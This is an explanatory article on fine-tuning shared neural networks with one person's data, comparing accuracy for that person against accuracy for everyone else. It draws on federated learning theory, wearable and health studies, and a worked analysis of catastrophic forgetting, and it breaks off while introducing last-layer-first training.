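# Fine-tuning a shared neural network on one person's data: accuracy for that person and for everyone else

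## One shared model, one person's data and two accuracy scores

Personalisation in machine learning means adjusting a model to work better for one user. A common method with neural networks is to start from a shared model, trained on data from many people, and fine-tune it by continuing the training on examples from one person, which produces a personal copy. Keyboards, speech recognisers, fitness trackers and handwriting readers are natural candidates because people type, talk, move and write differently. Fine-tuning usually makes the network more accurate for the person who supplied the examples, but often less accurate for everyone else.

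Simon, Nicolas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Few-shot Writer Adaptation via Multimodal In-Context Learning* that handwriting recognisers with good benchmark scores often struggle with writers whose style is rare in the training data. In *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Writer Adaptation for Real-World Handwritten Mathematical Expression Recognition*, Silva, Marqueses and Ilao (2026) took a recogniser that converts pictures of handwritten formulas into LaTeX, a markup language for mathematics, and fine-tuned it on 20 formulas from one writer. The share of that writer's 46 test formulas it transcribed exactly right rose from 50.0% to an average of 63.5% over five training runs. For a second writer, who wrote on paper, the shared model already scored 91.3%, and the same fine-tuning lowered the score to 89.6%. That drop amounts to getting one more formula wrong in four of the five runs, so it may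 be noise.

Silva and colleagues tested each personal copy of the recogniser only on the writer who had supplied its training samples. They therefore did not measure how training on twenty formulas from one writer affected the copy's accuracy on other people's handwriting.

### Training, fine-tuning and overfitting

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs examples with known answers through the network and computes a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of examples. One full pass through the training data is called an epoch.

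Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to an already trained network, using fewer, more specific examples and usually smaller steps. Silva and colleagues set the step size to 0.00001 and allowed at most 20 epochs.

A network with millions of weights can overfit, matching twenty training examples almost perfectly without getting better at predicting new ones. According to *Overfitting*, a page in Google's machine-learning course, the usual sign is that loss on the training examples keeps falling or levels off while loss on held-back examples begins to rise. The common remedy is to stop training at that point. In *FedAvg for HAR*, Peretti, De Luna and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise eight activities, such as walking, sitting and climbing stairs, from motion sensors worn by fifteen people. They had allowed up to 1,000 epochs but stopped after 65 because accuracy on held-back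 data had stopped improving.

Many experiments on personal copies come from federated learning, which trains one model across many devices or institutions without collecting their raw data. In a typical round, a server picks some of the devices and sends them the current weights. Each device trains the network on its own data for a few steps and returns an update, and the server averages the updates into a new shared model. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), a survey of the field, lists phone keyboards from Google and Apple among the early uses. Since every device can already train the network locally, making a personal copy requires little extra infrastructure. The device trains the finished shared model a little further on its own data and keeps the result.

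### Two scores for the same model

Own accuracy is a model's accuracy on unseen examples from the person it was adapted to. General accuracy is the same model's accuracy on unseen examples from other people or on a general test set. Reporting only own accuracy can make a narrow model look excellent.

Lin, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Is High Local Accuracy Enough?*, divided photographs of ten kinds of object among 20 simulated users and scored several published personalisation methods on both measures. As they made the division more lopsided, so that each user held mostly a few kinds of object, the own accuracy of one method, FedLog, rose from 76.8% to 88.9%, while its general accuracy fell from 29.3% to 19.5%. Own accuracy rose partly because the test became easier, since a model for a user whose photos are nearly all cats and ships mainly has to tell cats from ships. FedLog's models got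 0.00% right on kinds of object absent from a user's training photos.

Researchers test accuracy for "everyone else" on different kinds of data, which makes general scores hard to compare across studies. Lin and colleagues use a test set with every category in equal proportion. Peretti and colleagues pool the test data of all fifteen people, so each person's general score is based partly on their own movements, which inflates it slightly.

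### Three ways a person can differ from others

Each input x, such as an image of a word, has a correct answer y. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* sorts the differences between users by which probability involving x and y differs.

Input shift is a difference in the inputs, P(x). For example, two people write the same word with a different slant and stroke width. Rule shift is a difference in the correct answer for the same input, P(y | x). *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a keyboard that predicts the next word after "I live in the state of", where the correct word depends on where the user lives. Label shift is a difference in how often each answer occurs, P(y). For example, some groups of people use certain emoji that others never use.

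The type of shift determines whether a personal copy is necessary. Under pure input shift, one correct rule covers everybody, so one large shared model can in principle serve every writer. Under rule shift, a shared model without information about the user can't do this. A keyboard model, for example, must offer a Texan and an Ohioan the same state, and it will be wrong for at least one of them. Under label shift, the shared model's answers remain valid, but a personal copy gains accuracy by favouring the answers this person gives most often and loses accuracy on the rare ones.

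According to the same survey, most artificial experiments up to 2019 simulated users through label shift alone. Lin and colleagues' photo experiment does too. Such splits tend to produce large gains and large losses. Handwriting and speech may behave differently because input shift plays a bigger part in them.

### Four basic options

The simplest option is to use the shared model unchanged. The opposite extreme is to train a network on the one person's data alone. Mansour and colleagues compare the two using upper bounds on excess loss, which is how much higher a model's loss is than that of the best possible model for that person. For the person-only network the bound is roughly √(d/m₁), where d measures the network's capacity and m₁ is the number of examples from that person. For the shared model it is roughly √(d/m) plus a mismatch term, where m is the number of examples from everybody.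 The mismatch term is the largest gap any model of that type can have between its loss on this person's data and its loss on the pooled data. Adding users shrinks √(d/m) but does not remove the mismatch.

The average keyboard user supplies hundreds of examples while d runs to millions, so the person-only bound is useless for keyboards. But the bound is a worst-case guarantee, and real networks often do much better. In the activity study, each person contributed between 1,420 and 1,920 short stretches of sensor data, and all fifteen person-only networks had higher own accuracy than the network trained on everyone's pooled data. Part of that advantage may come from the test, because the training and test stretches came from the same recordings of about ten minutes per activity. The person-only networks had general accuracy between 0.3 and 0.6, compared with 0.89 for the pooled network.

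The third option is to fine-tune the shared model on the person's data. Peretti and colleagues trained a shared model by federated learning, and it reached a general accuracy of 0.81. After local fine-tuning, the personal copies scored above 0.8 on their owners' data and between 0.55 and 0.7 on general data. Their general accuracy was higher than that of the person-only networks but lower than that of the shared model. The trade-off can be much worse. On remote-sensing images from 135 clients, Lin and colleagues measured one method before and after fine-tuning and found that own accuracy rose by 15.75 points while general accuracy fell by 25.25 points. Longer fine-tuning tends to worsen the trade-off. *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2025) reports that additional epochs raised own accuracy but significantly reduced general accuracy.

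The fourth option trains on a mixture. Mansour and colleagues write it as

λ × (personal data) + (1 − λ) × (general data),

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the person's examples. At λ = 0 this is the shared model and at λ = 1 the person-only network. The drawback is cost. Every user needs a training run over the whole general dataset, and every device needs access to it, which defeats the purpose of federated learning. Fine-tuning does the expensive run once. But it puts all the general data first and all the personal data last, and Mansour and colleagues warn that this order invites catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data without the old.

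### Putting a weight on each score

Whether a given exchange is worthwhile depends on how much each score matters. An early statement of this came from Brasher, Roth and Wagle (2018), in *Sometimes You Want to Go Where Everybody Knows Your Name*, who proposed judging the model Mᵢ of user i by

α × L(Xᵢ, Mᵢ) + (1 − α) × L(D, Mᵢ).

L is the loss, Xᵢ is that user's data, D is all users' data combined, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on personal performance. A lower total is better. Brasher and colleagues read α as the amount of forgetting a developer will tolerate, and suggest raising it as a user's data accumulates. Unlike λ, which sets what goes into training, α sets how the outcome is scored.

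Brasher and colleagues tested the idea on a dataset of sentences from reviews, where the task is to classify each sentence as positive or negative. They simulated the users by randomly dividing the 200 most positive and 200 most negative words among them and giving each user the sentences that contained that user's words. They then trained one small network per user and compared each network with an ensemble that averages the predictions of all the users' networks. With eight users, the accuracies, averaged over 15 trials, were as follows.

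| Model | Own accuracy | General accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network trained on one user alone | 0.795 | 0.697 |
| Average of all eight networks | 0.773 | 0.772 |

Moving from the ensemble to the single-user network gains 0.022 in own accuracy and loses 0.075 in general accuracy. The two models tie when

α × 0.022 = (1 − α) × 0.075,

which gives α = 0.075 / (0.075 + 0.022), or about 0.77. (The formula works with accuracies as well as losses; only the direction of "better" flips.) Anyone who puts more than 77% of the weight on the user's own sentences should prefer the single-user network, and anyone below that the ensemble. With five users the break-even point was 0.91. With two or three the ensemble was marginally ahead on both scores, so no value of α favoured the single-user network.

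Brasher and colleagues call their split a pathological case, and real people share far more vocabulary than these users did. The 0.77 figure illustrates the method but provides little information about any actual population.

The same arithmetic works for fine-tuning. In *Test-Time Robust Personalization for Federated Learning*, Jiang and Lin (2022) fine-tuned a shared image classifier on each simulated user's photos, again with a lopsided mix of categories. Accuracy on the user's own photos rose from 64.3% to 87.8%, and accuracy on other users' photos fell from 64.3% to 32.6%, so the break-even α is about 0.57. With a more even mix of categories, the gain was only 5 points and the loss 13, which puts the break-even at about 0.72. Fine-tuning did less harm in this second case, but justifying it took a stronger preference for own accuracy because the gain shrank proportionally more than the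 loss.

### One copy per person, or one network for everyone

α has a concrete reading if it stands for a share of use. Suppose a fraction α of the inputs a model will meet resemble the person's past data and the rest resemble general data. The weighted sum of the two accuracies is then simply the accuracy the model will have in service. What α is likely to be depends on who uses the model.

If each person has a personal copy, α is close to 1. Losing general accuracy doesn't matter as long as the owner keeps producing the same sort of input. It starts to matter when the owner's mix of categories changes or when someone else uses the device. On photos degraded by noise, fog or blur, with each user's usual mix of categories, Jiang and Lin's personal copies scored 80.9% and the shared model 52.1%. On a separately collected set of similar photos, the personal copies led by 81.0% to 50.1%. They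 did much worse than the shared model only when the mix of categories changed.

Peretti and colleagues tested the extreme version of that change. They deleted one of the eight activities from each person's data, trained as before, and then tested the networks on the deleted activity. Networks trained only on that person's data necessarily scored zero. The federated shared model recognised the activity better than the personal copy did for all fifteen people. They suggest that a device could use the shared model from before fine-tuning to screen for unusual activities, which requires storing both networks.

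If one network serves everyone, fine-tuning it on one person's data lowers accuracy for all the other users, and that person may account for only a thousandth of the use. At that share (α = 0.001), the gain that Jiang and Lin measured for the person would raise average accuracy by a fortieth of a point, while the loss they measured for everyone else would lower it by nearly 32 points.

Developers still have good reasons to keep a single network. It works for people who have supplied no data, and staff can check it by hand before release, which nobody can do for a million personal copies. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes the usual safeguard, a staged rollout in which a small share of users get the new network first, so the developer can withdraw it before a fault affects too many people. Developers can also personalise the single network with adapters, small sets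 of extra weights for each person, while keeping the shared weights fixed.

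## How much a person gains, and how much data that takes

A personal copy that relies on the person's own few examples may learn patterns that are there by chance. For instance, five recordings of someone walking may all come from a day when they carried a heavy bag. A copy that relies on everyone's data has plenty of examples, but it fits the average person, so its predictions are worse the more this person differs from that average. The best model usually uses both, and relies more on the person's own data as more of it accumulates.

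### The best weight in the simplest case

Estimating a single number illustrates the balance between shared and personal data. Suppose a wristband estimates how hard its wearer swings an arm while walking. The manufacturer has measured so many people that it knows the population average, μ, exactly. People's true values vary around μ with variance t, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. The wearer's true value is θ. The wristband takes n readings from its wearer, which vary around θ with variance s because no two walks are alike. The average of the n readings, ȳ, varies less, with variance s/n.

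The wristband combines the two sources with a weight w between 0 and 1:

estimate = w × ȳ + (1 − w) × μ.

The estimate misses θ by w × (ȳ − θ) + (1 − w) × (μ − θ). The noise in the readings has nothing to do with how unusual the wearer is, so the cross term averages out when one squares the miss. The expected squared error is

w² × s/n + (1 − w)² × t.

Raising w increases the part that comes from noise and reduces the part that comes from the wearer being unlike the average. The total is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero, which means w × s/n = (1 − w) × t. Solving for w gives

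w = t / (t + s/n).

At that weight, the expected squared error is (1 − w) × t. Using the population average alone gives an error of t, so w is also the fraction of that error the wearer's data removes.

Take t = 0.04 and s = 1, so that people differ from one another much less than one person's readings do.

| Personal examples (n) | Best weight (w) | Error of population average | Error of personal data alone | Error of best blend |
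| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.033 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.008 |

With five readings, using only the wearer's data gives five times the error of ignoring it. With 25 readings, the two approaches have equal error, and a blend of the two has half as much. With 100 readings, the wearer's data alone is nearly as accurate as the blend.

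The tie falls at n = s/t. If people differed twice as much (t = 0.08), it would fall at 12 or 13 readings. If the readings were four times as noisy (s = 4), it would fall at 100. Later readings also help less, since the first 25 remove half of the error and the next 75 remove only another 30% of the original error.

In this case w is the same as λ, the share of weight that a training mixture gives to personal data, because minimising squared loss on such a mixture produces exactly this blend. Fine-tuning reaches a blend step by step, starting at μ and moving the estimate a fixed fraction of the remaining distance towards ȳ each time. If that fraction is a tenth, the weight on ȳ after k steps is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, and the best number of steps is about 2 for 5 readings, 7 for 25 and 15 for 100. Fine-tuning on five examples until the network fits them in effect sets w close to 1, when the best value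 is 0.17.

By the same arithmetic, if the wristband uses the owner's blend for another person picked at random, the expected error rises from t to (1 + w) × t. That increase equals the drop in the owner's error, w × t. With 25 readings, the owner's error drops from 0.04 to 0.02 and the other person's rises to 0.06. In real networks, fine-tuning can take more accuracy from other users than it gives the owner, as it did in Jiang and Lin's more lopsided photo experiment.

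Some owners also lose accuracy, even at the best weight. For a wearer whose true value equals the population average, blending in noisy readings can only add error. If true values follow a bell curve, the population average has a lower expected error than the blend for half of all people at n = 5, about 44% at n = 25 and about 32% at n = 100. Their losses are small. At n = 25, the largest possible expected loss is 0.01, while the average gain is 0.02. A study should therefore be expected to leave a few people slightly worse off even when the method works.

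### Extending the result to whole models

A classifier has many adjustable values instead of one, and nobody knows t or s for each of them. Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues derived a guarantee for this case, in which a developer trains on a weighted mixture of a small accurate source and a large inaccurate one. Here the small source is the person's data and the large one is general data. Let m be the total number of examples and β the fraction that are personal, with d again standing for the model's capacity. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the trained model's error on the person's data exceeds that of the best possible model by at most about

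2 × √(d/m) × √(λ²/β + (1 − λ)²/(1 − β)) + 2 × (1 − λ) × A.

The part with the square roots is the noise. It is smallest when λ = β, meaning that every example counts equally. If 1% of the examples are personal and the developer gives them half the total weight, the noise is about five times larger than with equal weighting.

A measures the mismatch between the two sources and has two components. The first is how easily a model of this type can tell the person's inputs from everyone else's, which corresponds to input shift. The second is the lowest combined error that any single model can reach on both sources, which is high under rule shift. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes Ben-David as concluding that when this error is high, there is no hope of getting a good model for the person by training on general data alone.

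With a practically unlimited supply of general data, both parts of the bound become straight lines in λ, so the bound is lowest at one end. General data should get nearly all the weight until there are d/A² personal examples, after which the developer should discard it. Blitzer and colleagues illustrated this by classifying Amazon product reviews as positive or negative, with clothing reviews standing in for the person's data. Their estimates of d and A put the switch at 3,130 clothing reviews. When they varied the weight and measured the errors, the curves had roughly the shape of the bound, and the best weight on clothing reviews rose as they added more. The bound's values were useless as error estimates, though, because for some pairs of products the mismatch term alone was higher than the error rate from guessing.

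In the simple model, the best estimate always gives some weight to the population average. Under the bound, as the person's own data grows, it eventually becomes best to ignore the general data. They differ because the bound adds the worst-case noise to the worst-case mismatch. In the simple model, noise and mismatch are independent errors that partly cancel, so a mixture can be more accurate than either the person's data or the population average alone.

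Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, obtained a similar either-or result for K people with about n examples each. They assumed that each person has one ideal set of weights. R² is the average squared distance between those ideal sets and their mean, so it plays the part of t. Up to constant factors, the excess loss is at most

1/(K × n) + R² for the shared model, and 1/n for a model trained on one person's data alone.

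Chen and colleagues also proved that in the hardest cases no method can get an error below the smaller of 1/n and R², plus 1/(K × n). The shared model is therefore near-optimal when R² is below about 1/n, and the person-only model is near-optimal when R² is above that. They suggest that a developer who doesn't know R² can train both models, test them and deploy the one with the lower error.

The theorem is consistent with the table above, where a blend beat both extremes, because "near-optimal" ignores constant factors. In the simple model, the blend's error is always at least half that of the better extreme, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between errors that differ by a factor of two. Chen and colleagues themselves warn that such constants matter in practice. In *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees*,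 Yu, He and colleagues (2025) analysed learning shared and local models together, and argue that neither extreme need be optimal when people differ moderately.

Deep networks break the assumptions behind both guarantees:

- Chen and colleagues assume a bounded, smooth loss with a single lowest point, and for their lower limit, people with similar amounts of data. A deep network's loss has a great many low points. Swapping two of its internal units leaves every output unchanged but moves the weights, so the distance between two people's weights says little about how much the people differ.
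- The bound from Blitzer and colleagues depends on d, like the one from Mansour and colleagues, and is just as loose for a deep network. With d at one million and the same A as in the review experiment, the switch to personal data alone would come at about two million examples, whereas the person-only networks of Peretti and colleagues beat the pooled one on own accuracy with fewer than 2,000.

Both results concern a model that fits its training data as well as possible, wherever training began, so they don't describe fine-tuning either. A fine-tuned network starts with features learned from many people and only has to adjust them to one person's data, so it can plausibly manage with far fewer examples than a network trained from scratch. The shape of the curve does carry over from the theory. Gains are large at first and then level off, and a model trained only on one person's data does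 worse when data is scarce but catches up later.

### How gains grow with personal data

Recent health research matches the predicted pattern in some tasks but not in others. *Optimising supervised machine learning algorithms predicting cigarette cravings and lapses* tested models that predict when people who are giving up smoking will lapse. The models were trained on other participants' records plus 0, 10, 20 or 30% of the target participant's own. They were scored with F1, which combines the share of lapses caught with the share of predicted lapses that were correct (1 is perfect). The median F1 for lapses was 0.286 with no personal data, 0.400 with 10%, and between 0.500 and 0.542 with 20 to 30%.

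Scores varied widely between participants throughout. With no personal data, the middle half of participants ranged from 0 to 0.571, and even at 20 to 30% they ranged from 0.308 to 0.667. The median AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen lapse a higher score than a randomly chosen non-lapse, rose only from 0.655 to 0.694, which is within the noise. For cravings, personal data didn't help. The median F1 was 0.424 without it and 0.400 with 30%. This may be because cravings vary more from moment to moment than from person to person, which in the simple model means a large s, a small t and a best weight close to zero.

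Gesture recognition needs much less data. In *Pre-training, personalization, and self-calibration*, researchers fine-tuned a network that reads electrical signals from muscles, using a single one-second recording of each gesture from the new user. *From Functional Nanomaterials to Trustworthy Wearable Sensing Systems*, a recent review, cites a thumb sleeve with two stretch sensors. Its network first trained on 45 minutes of unlabelled movement, then reached 91.7 to 94.2% accuracy after five labelled repetitions per gesture. Deliberate gestures are distinct and repeatable, so s is small and a few examples help a lot.

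*Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone* (2026) cites earlier findings that fine-tuning a language model on a user's history helps more when that history is longer.

The most complete curve of accuracy against amount of personal data comes from *From Lab to Real World* (Stojchevska, De Brouwer and colleagues, 2023), in which 18 people wore a wristband and labelled their own activities during normal life. The researchers trained a network on a public dataset of ten people who performed activities on request. It scored 100% on people from that dataset it had not trained on, but only 62% on four activities in the wristband wearers' data. (All scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on each activity.) They then kept the network's early layers fixed and continued training the later ones on 20 to 100% of a personal training set, which held at most 35 minutes of recordings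 of those activities per person.

| Share of personal set used | Mean balanced accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 62% | 25 points |
| 20% | 70% | 20 points |
| 40% | 73% | 21 points |
| 60% | 76% | 18 points |
| 80% | 78% | 19 points |
| 100% | 79% | 18 points |

The first fifth of the data, at most seven minutes, produced almost half of the total gain. The simple formula fits the curve closely if the gain grows in proportion to n/(n + k), as w does, and k equals 39% of the personal set. It then predicts gains of 8, 12, 14, 16 and 17 points after each successive fifth of the data, and the measured gains are 8, 11, 14, 16 and 17. This match doesn't prove the formula, because two adjustable numbers were fitted to only five points and accuracy is a different measure from squared error, but the gain clearly grows more slowly as data is added.

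Using a better shared model improved accuracy more than all of this tuning did. Networks trained on the other participants' everyday recordings scored 84 to 85% on the same four activities without any data from the person. On the full set of five activities, such a network averaged 80%, and fine-tuning added up to 6 points. Fine-tuning helped more when the shared model had been trained on a smaller amount of general data.

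*Toward the Personalization of Biceps Fatigue Detection Model for Gym Activity* (Elshafei, Costa and Shihab, 2022) measured how much general data can replace personal data. Twenty-five volunteers lifted a dumbbell until tired, and a model used wrist sensor readings to distinguish fatigued repetitions from fresh ones. One version trained only on the person's own repetitions. The other added data from the rest of the group, giving more weight to people with similar builds and movements. The models were small neural networks combined by boosting, which trains models in sequence and concentrates on earlier mistakes, so the experiment tests mixing group data with personal data rather than fine-tuning.

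| Person's own repetitions in training | Own data alone | Own data plus similar people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 (10%) | 62.48% | 87.37% |
| 15 (20%) | 74.68% | 92.74% |
| 30 (40%) | 87.37% | 93.88% |
| 45 (60%) | 92.99% | 94.78% |

Elshafei and colleagues found that a model trained on 15 of a person's repetitions plus data from similar people matched one trained on 45 of the person's repetitions alone. A model with no data from the person and no weighting by similarity scored 82.41%. The person-only model scored 99.30% when trained on all of the person's training data, higher than any mixture they tried. This agrees with the prediction that other people's data eventually stops helping. The 99.30% score may be somewhat too high, because repetitions from the same set share a single fatigue label and resemble one another.

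### When one person's data is enough by itself

Several studies have found that models trained only on one person's data perform much better than shared ones. *Bioinformatics-Inspired IMU Stride Sequence Modeling for Fatigue Detection Using Spectral–Entropy Features* reports 97.7% mean accuracy in detecting runners' fatigue with models trained on each runner separately, while models tested on runners they had not trained on gave modest and very uneven results. These were random forests, which average many decision trees.

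The largest gap between networks trained on one person and networks trained on other people is in *A Comparison of Personalized and Generalized Approaches to Emotion Recognition* (Li and Washington, 2024). The study classified 15 people's body signals, such as heart activity and skin conductance, as neutral, stressed or amused. Networks trained only on the person being tested averaged 95.06% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 9.24 points between people. Networks trained on the other 14 people averaged 67.65%, with a standard deviation of 13.48 points.

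The gap is probably smaller than it looks. Li and Washington used the same settings for every network and did not tune the shared ones, and other researchers have reached 80% or more on this dataset with shared models. Each person's test data also came from the end of the same emotional episode that supplied the training data. Each example covered less than a tenth of a second, so a person's 36-minute recording yields tens of thousands of examples, but neighbouring ones are nearly identical. The n in the formula counts only independent examples, and there were far fewer of those. A network can score well on such a test by recognising the recording session instead of the emotion. The review of wearable sensors asks researchers to state whether the user took the device off and put it back on between calibration and testing, because that would expose this problem.

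Li and Washington also trained a shared network on all 15 people, including the one they tested. Its average accuracy was 66.95%, statistically indistinguishable from that of the network that had never trained on that person. When every example counts equally, one person in fifteen makes up under 7% of the training weight, which was evidently far too little for this task. *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals* reports the same pattern for one driver in a partly automated car. Training on other drivers gave 50% accuracy, adding this driver's data to theirs gave 54%, and training on this driver's data alone did better still. Because it tested a single driver, the study shows only that the approach is feasible. Still, the two studies together suggest that adding a person's data to the general pool achieves little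 unless the developer also raises its weight, either through λ or by fine-tuning on it afterwards.

In pain estimation, by contrast, each person has too little data. In *Uncertainty quantification in neural-network based pain intensity estimation*, Ozek, Lu and colleagues (2024) used skin conductance recordings from 87 people, with about 99 observations each, taken while a device applied heat. Their networks predict a range for the pain level on a scale from 0 to 4. A narrower range is better at the same coverage, which is the share of true values that fall inside the range.

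| Coverage | One shared network | 87 person-only networks | Four networks for clusters of similar people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.96 | 1.63 | 0.37–0.59 |
| 75% | 2.28 | 2.44 | 1.38–1.77 |
| 85% | 2.52 | 2.89 | 1.69–2.04 |
| 95% | 3.14 | 3.12 | 2.38–2.81 |

The person-only networks did worse than the shared one at every level except 95%, where the two performed equally. Ozek and colleagues attribute this to the small number of observations per person. They trained every personal network from scratch, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning the shared network would also have done worse.

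The cluster networks did best, as expected of a model between the two extremes, but part of their advantage may be artificial. To form the clusters, the researchers averaged each person's signals separately at every pain level, which requires knowing the person's pain level. A clinic would have to record a new patient at each level before assigning them to a cluster this way. The averages may also have included test data.

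### Who gains and who loses

Accuracy can fall for some people even when the average improves. *Retrieval-Augmented Personalization with Foundation Models for Wearable Stress Detection* (2026) points out that most evaluations of personalised models report only average performance across users. Chen and colleagues show that, with K people who have equal amounts of data, one person's excess loss can be as much as K times the average.

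When researchers report results for each person, most people gain and a few lose. *Enabling Eating Detection in a Free-living Environment* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2022) used an Apple Watch's motion sensors to detect whether the wearer was eating. For each person, the researchers trained a shared network on everyone else, then fine-tuned it for two epochs on 60% of that person's days and tested it on the last 20%. Fine-tuning improved results for eleven of the twelve people. The average AUC was 0.872 after fine-tuning (standard deviation 0.099), compared with 0.818 or 0.825 for the shared networks, depending on the test. These averages cover slightly different groups of people, so the gain of about 0.05 is approximate.

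In the everyday activity data, Stojchevska and colleagues found that whether anyone lost accuracy depended on the quality of the shared model. When they fine-tuned the network trained on the most everyday data, all 18 people gained, three of them by more than 10 points and some by almost nothing. A few people lost accuracy when the shared network had been trained on fewer everyday recordings, and four did when it had been trained on requested movements. The researchers suggest that a small personal dataset can shift such a fragile network's decisions in unexpected directions, and that some participants had mislabelled their own activities. Wrong labels raise s, and they do the most damage when there are few other examples to offset them. Stojchevska and colleagues also noticed that people who resembled the rest of the group gained little, as the simple model predicts.

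Only one of Li and Washington's fifteen participants did worse with a network trained only on their own data. This person, the first participant, scored 68.36% with their own network and 82.69% with the shared network that included their data. The other fourteen all did better with their own networks, and five of them scored 100%. The researchers found that the first participant's signals, and those of a second participant whose own network also did poorly, had unusual averages and spreads, but they couldn't identify the cause. Neither person's mix of emotions was unusual.

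Panic attacks are harder to predict, and the differences between people are larger than the average gain. *Development of personalized machine learning models for predicting panic attacks* compared shared and personal models of college students using four standard algorithms. The shared models did no better than chance with any of the four. The personal models beat them by a statistically significant margin only with logistic regression, scoring 1.18 times as high. Scores were roughly twice the chance level for the students the personal models fitted well, and no better than chance for the rest. The researchers grouped the students by the models' test scores, which guarantees some gap between the groups, so the grouping shows how much results varied but can't be used to predict who will benefit.

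The activity, eating, fatigue, pain and emotion experiments tested each personal model only on its owner's data, so they don't show how much accuracy anyone else would have lost by using the same models.

Chen and colleagues propose training both models and keeping the better one, which would protect most of the people who lose accuracy. The comparison requires setting aside some of the person's own examples, leaving fewer for training from an already small supply. With 50 test examples and a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone typically moves the measured accuracy by almost 6 points in either direction, as much as the average gain from fine-tuning in the everyday activity data.

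## Why accuracy for everyone else falls

At each step, the training algorithm moves the weights against the gradient, which lists how much the batch's loss would change if each weight rose slightly. During shared training, a batch mixes examples from many people, so a change that helps one writer and hurts twenty others usually raises the loss, and the algorithm avoids it. During fine-tuning, every example comes from one writer, so harm to the others doesn't affect the loss and nothing prevents it. Catastrophic forgetting builds up over many such steps.

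By the end of shared training, the gradients from different people roughly cancel. One writer's examples may push a certain weight up while everyone else's together push it down equally hard, so the weight stays put. Fine-tuning on that writer's examples alone leaves only the writer's gradient g, so the weight starts to move. For a small step of size η, the writer's loss falls by about η × |g|², where |g|² is the sum of the squared entries of g. The summed loss of all the others rises by about the same amount, because their combined gradient was roughly −g.

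The first rise in other people's loss is negligible when averaged over thousands of people, and most of the damage comes from further training. The shared weights start near the minimum of the other people's average loss, where the loss grows with the square of the distance moved. Ten steps in one direction therefore do about a hundred times the harm of one step. The gain for the person whose data is used grows only in proportion to the distance at first, then levels off as the network fits their examples.

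A higher loss on the writer's data can also cause more forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper bound on the forgetting in a single step, equal to the step size times the square root of the loss on the current batch. With squared error, this is because the gradient is proportional to the error, which is the square root of the loss. The first batches from an unusual writer can therefore do the most harm, because the shared model makes its largest errors on them.

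The loss of accuracy also depends on which weights fine-tuning changes. The early layers of an image network turn pixels into features, such as edges, curves and textures, and the last layer combines these features into a score for each possible answer. Every user and every answer depends on the same features, so changing one of them alters predictions for inputs that were not in the person's data.

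### One step, worked through

Minghui Chen, Hrad Ghoukasian and colleagues analysed this effect in *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, using a network small enough to solve by hand. Its first layer computes features from the input, and its last layer adds them up with weights. Each person's correct answer depends on some common features, which matter to everybody, plus one private feature with weight λ. The shared model starts with every feature correct and the right last-layer weights on the common features, but it gives the private ones zero weight.

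Their lemma describes the first layer after one step of fine-tuning on person i's data. On average, feature j changes from bⱼ to

bⱼ + η × λ × vⱼ × pᵢ,

where η is the step size, vⱼ is the last layer's weight on feature j, and pᵢ is the person's private feature. The step mixes some of the private feature into every feature the last layer already uses, and it mixes in the most where the last layer's weight is largest. The features that matter most to everyone therefore change the most.

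In a simple example, Ana's correct answer is 2a + b and Ben's is 2a + c, where a is a feature common to both, and a, b and c are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The shared model predicts 2a for both people, so its mean squared error is 1 for each.

Now fine-tune for one step on Ana's data with η = 0.1. Here λ = 1 and v = 2, so the common feature becomes a + 0.2b. The same step raises the last layer's weight on b from 0 to 0.1. The new prediction is

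2 × (a + 0.2b) + 0.1b = 2a + 0.5b.

Ana's mean squared error falls from 1 to 0.25. Ben's error is now 0.5b − c, so his mean squared error is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Four-fifths of the shift comes through the common feature and one-fifth through the last layer.

The harm spreads further when a network has several outputs, as any classifier does. Suppose a second output, for a letter Ana never writes, should equal 3a. After the step, the network computes 3 × (a + 0.2b) = 3a + 0.6b instead. If the step had changed only the first output's last-layer weights, the second output would still be 3a. Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues call such changes to shared features "federated feature distortion".

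A result about one training step gives the direction of the change but can't predict how much a network will forget over a whole run. Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, tested the limits of this kind of local reasoning. They fine-tuned language models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights and tracked 64 facts that each model should keep. For each fact they measured a margin, the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of the strongest alternative. A fact counts as forgotten once its margin drops below zero.

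Su and Zhang used small test changes to the weights to predict the effects of other small changes almost perfectly, with correlations between 0.974 and 0.998. But five preregistered predictions about forgetting over a full run failed. In the smallest model, forgetting a single fact took a change in the weights about 18 times larger than any they had used to check their method. Accuracy can also hold steady for a while and then drop, because a margin can shrink for many steps before the answer changes.

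### Training the last layer first

If changing the shared features causes the loss, a method that changes them less should reduce general accuracy less. Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues tested such a method, which Ananya Kumar and colleagues had proposed in 2022 for non-federated training. It first trains only the last layer on the person's data, then the whole network.

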